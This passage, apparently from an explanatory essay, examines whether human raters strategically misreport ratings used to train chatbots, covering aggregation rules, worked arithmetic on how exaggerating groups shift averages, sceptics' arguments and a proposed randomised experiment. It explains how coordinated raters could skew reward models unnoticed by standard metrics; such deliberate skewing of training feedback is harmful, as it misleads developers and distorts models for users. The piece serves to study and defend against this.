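Switching from a majority vote to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the effect of replacing all the men with women. Having more training examples doesn't explain the gap, because averaging did almost as well and, like a majority vote, leaves only one rating per answer. Using only unanimous answers may have done poorly because raters seldom agreed, which left little data.

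Ali and colleagues did not look for misreporting. Their participants knew that the ratings would help train future models, so some may have had an agenda, but there is no way to tell from the data. The experiment gives a rough idea of how much a coordinated group could shift a model. Replacing one group's presumably honest ratings with another's moved the models by 3.5 to 5 points. An honest group that supplied a tenth of the ratings would presumably move them much less.

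A group that exaggerates could have a larger effect. Suppose nine tenths of raters give an answer an average toxicity of 2.8 out of 5, and the remaining tenth honestly think it deserves 3.2. Honest ratings from that tenth raise the overall average by 0.04. If they all report 5 instead, they raise it by 0.22, more than five times as much. Nobody seems to have measured whether a trained model's behavior would change in proportion.

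A developer might not notice such a shift. In *Aligning to Illusions*, reward models trained on unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard evaluation metrics. The paper interprets this as a failure of the metrics, but it could also mean that the labels didn't matter much. To find out, one would have to train policies on those reward models and compare the policies' answers.

### The sceptics' case

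Wojtowicz and colleagues remarked in August 2026, without offering measurements, that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots. The remark still carries some weight, because people who design strategyproof methods would benefit if the problem were bigger.

The experiments give some support to the idea that hired raters do little strategic misreporting. People manipulate much less when they don't know how others will vote, and hired raters don't know that. They usually don't see what the model learned from their ratings either, so they can't improve their lies from round to round as the Karlsruhe students did. Many will never use the model, so they have less reason to lie. The unstable ratings are also evidence for this, because someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 isn't trying to steer the model.

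However, unstable raters make it easier for other people's campaigns to succeed. Suppose 90 of 100 raters are attentive and honest, and 40% of their choices favor the full answer over the careful one. The other ten always pick the full answer, which gets 46 of the 100 votes and loses. If half of the 90 tossed a coin instead, the full answer would get 50.5 votes on average, a narrow majority, because the coin tosses would split evenly rather than favor the careful answer.

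Wojtowicz and colleagues also expect the stakes to rise as algorithms make more decisions. A transplant patient who helps train the system that ranks patients has a far stronger motive to lie than a contractor who scores jokes, and probably more interest in learning how the system combines ratings. How people rate today's chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave in such cases, and the low rates of manipulation found in the laboratory come from experiments with stakes of a few euros.

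### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would randomly assign raters to three equal groups. One group would learn that the developer averages their scores, one that it takes the median, and one nothing about the aggregation rule. Within each group, half the raters would have a stake in the trained model and half would receive a flat fee.

Raters' stake in the model could be artificial or real. An experimenter could assign each rater a target, such as bolder or more cautious medical answers, and pay them more the closer the model comes to it. The experimenter could then detect every misreport, because each rater's target is known, but the preferences would be invented. For a real stake, the raters could be members of a patients' association that will use the model afterwards. *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) offers a precedent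 for a real stake. It compared average and median voting in the field, on the division of a budget between two public projects, though it studied how many people would take part.

With real preferences, the experimenter can't see what a rater truly thinks. But if raters are randomly assigned to rules and stakes, the groups should hold similar opinions, so any systematic difference in their ratings must come from the rule or the stake. The distance of scores from the middle of the scale is a better measure of exaggeration than the average score, because raters who like an answer push its score up while those who dislike it push it down, and these effects mostly cancel out in the average.

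Some answers should also appear twice, to measure how unstable the ratings are. Because of that instability, the test needs many people. If the distance from the middle has a standard deviation of 25 points across raters, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups 80% of the time takes about 390 raters per group, each giving one rating. Six groups would need about 2,350 raters, a little over twice as many as Ali and colleagues recruited. Collecting several ratings from each person would reduce the number.

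The experiment should run for several rounds, with raters seeing the model's new answers after each, because people in the laboratory exaggerated more with practice. After the last round, the experimenter would train a reward model and a policy several times on each group's ratings, to check whether differences between groups exceed the variation between training runs.

If raters who know the rule and have a stake score no differently from the others, the sceptics are right, at least for stakes of that size. If they exaggerate under the average but not under the median, and the policies differ too, developers have a reason to use strategyproof rules. Raters might also misreport without changing the resulting policies.
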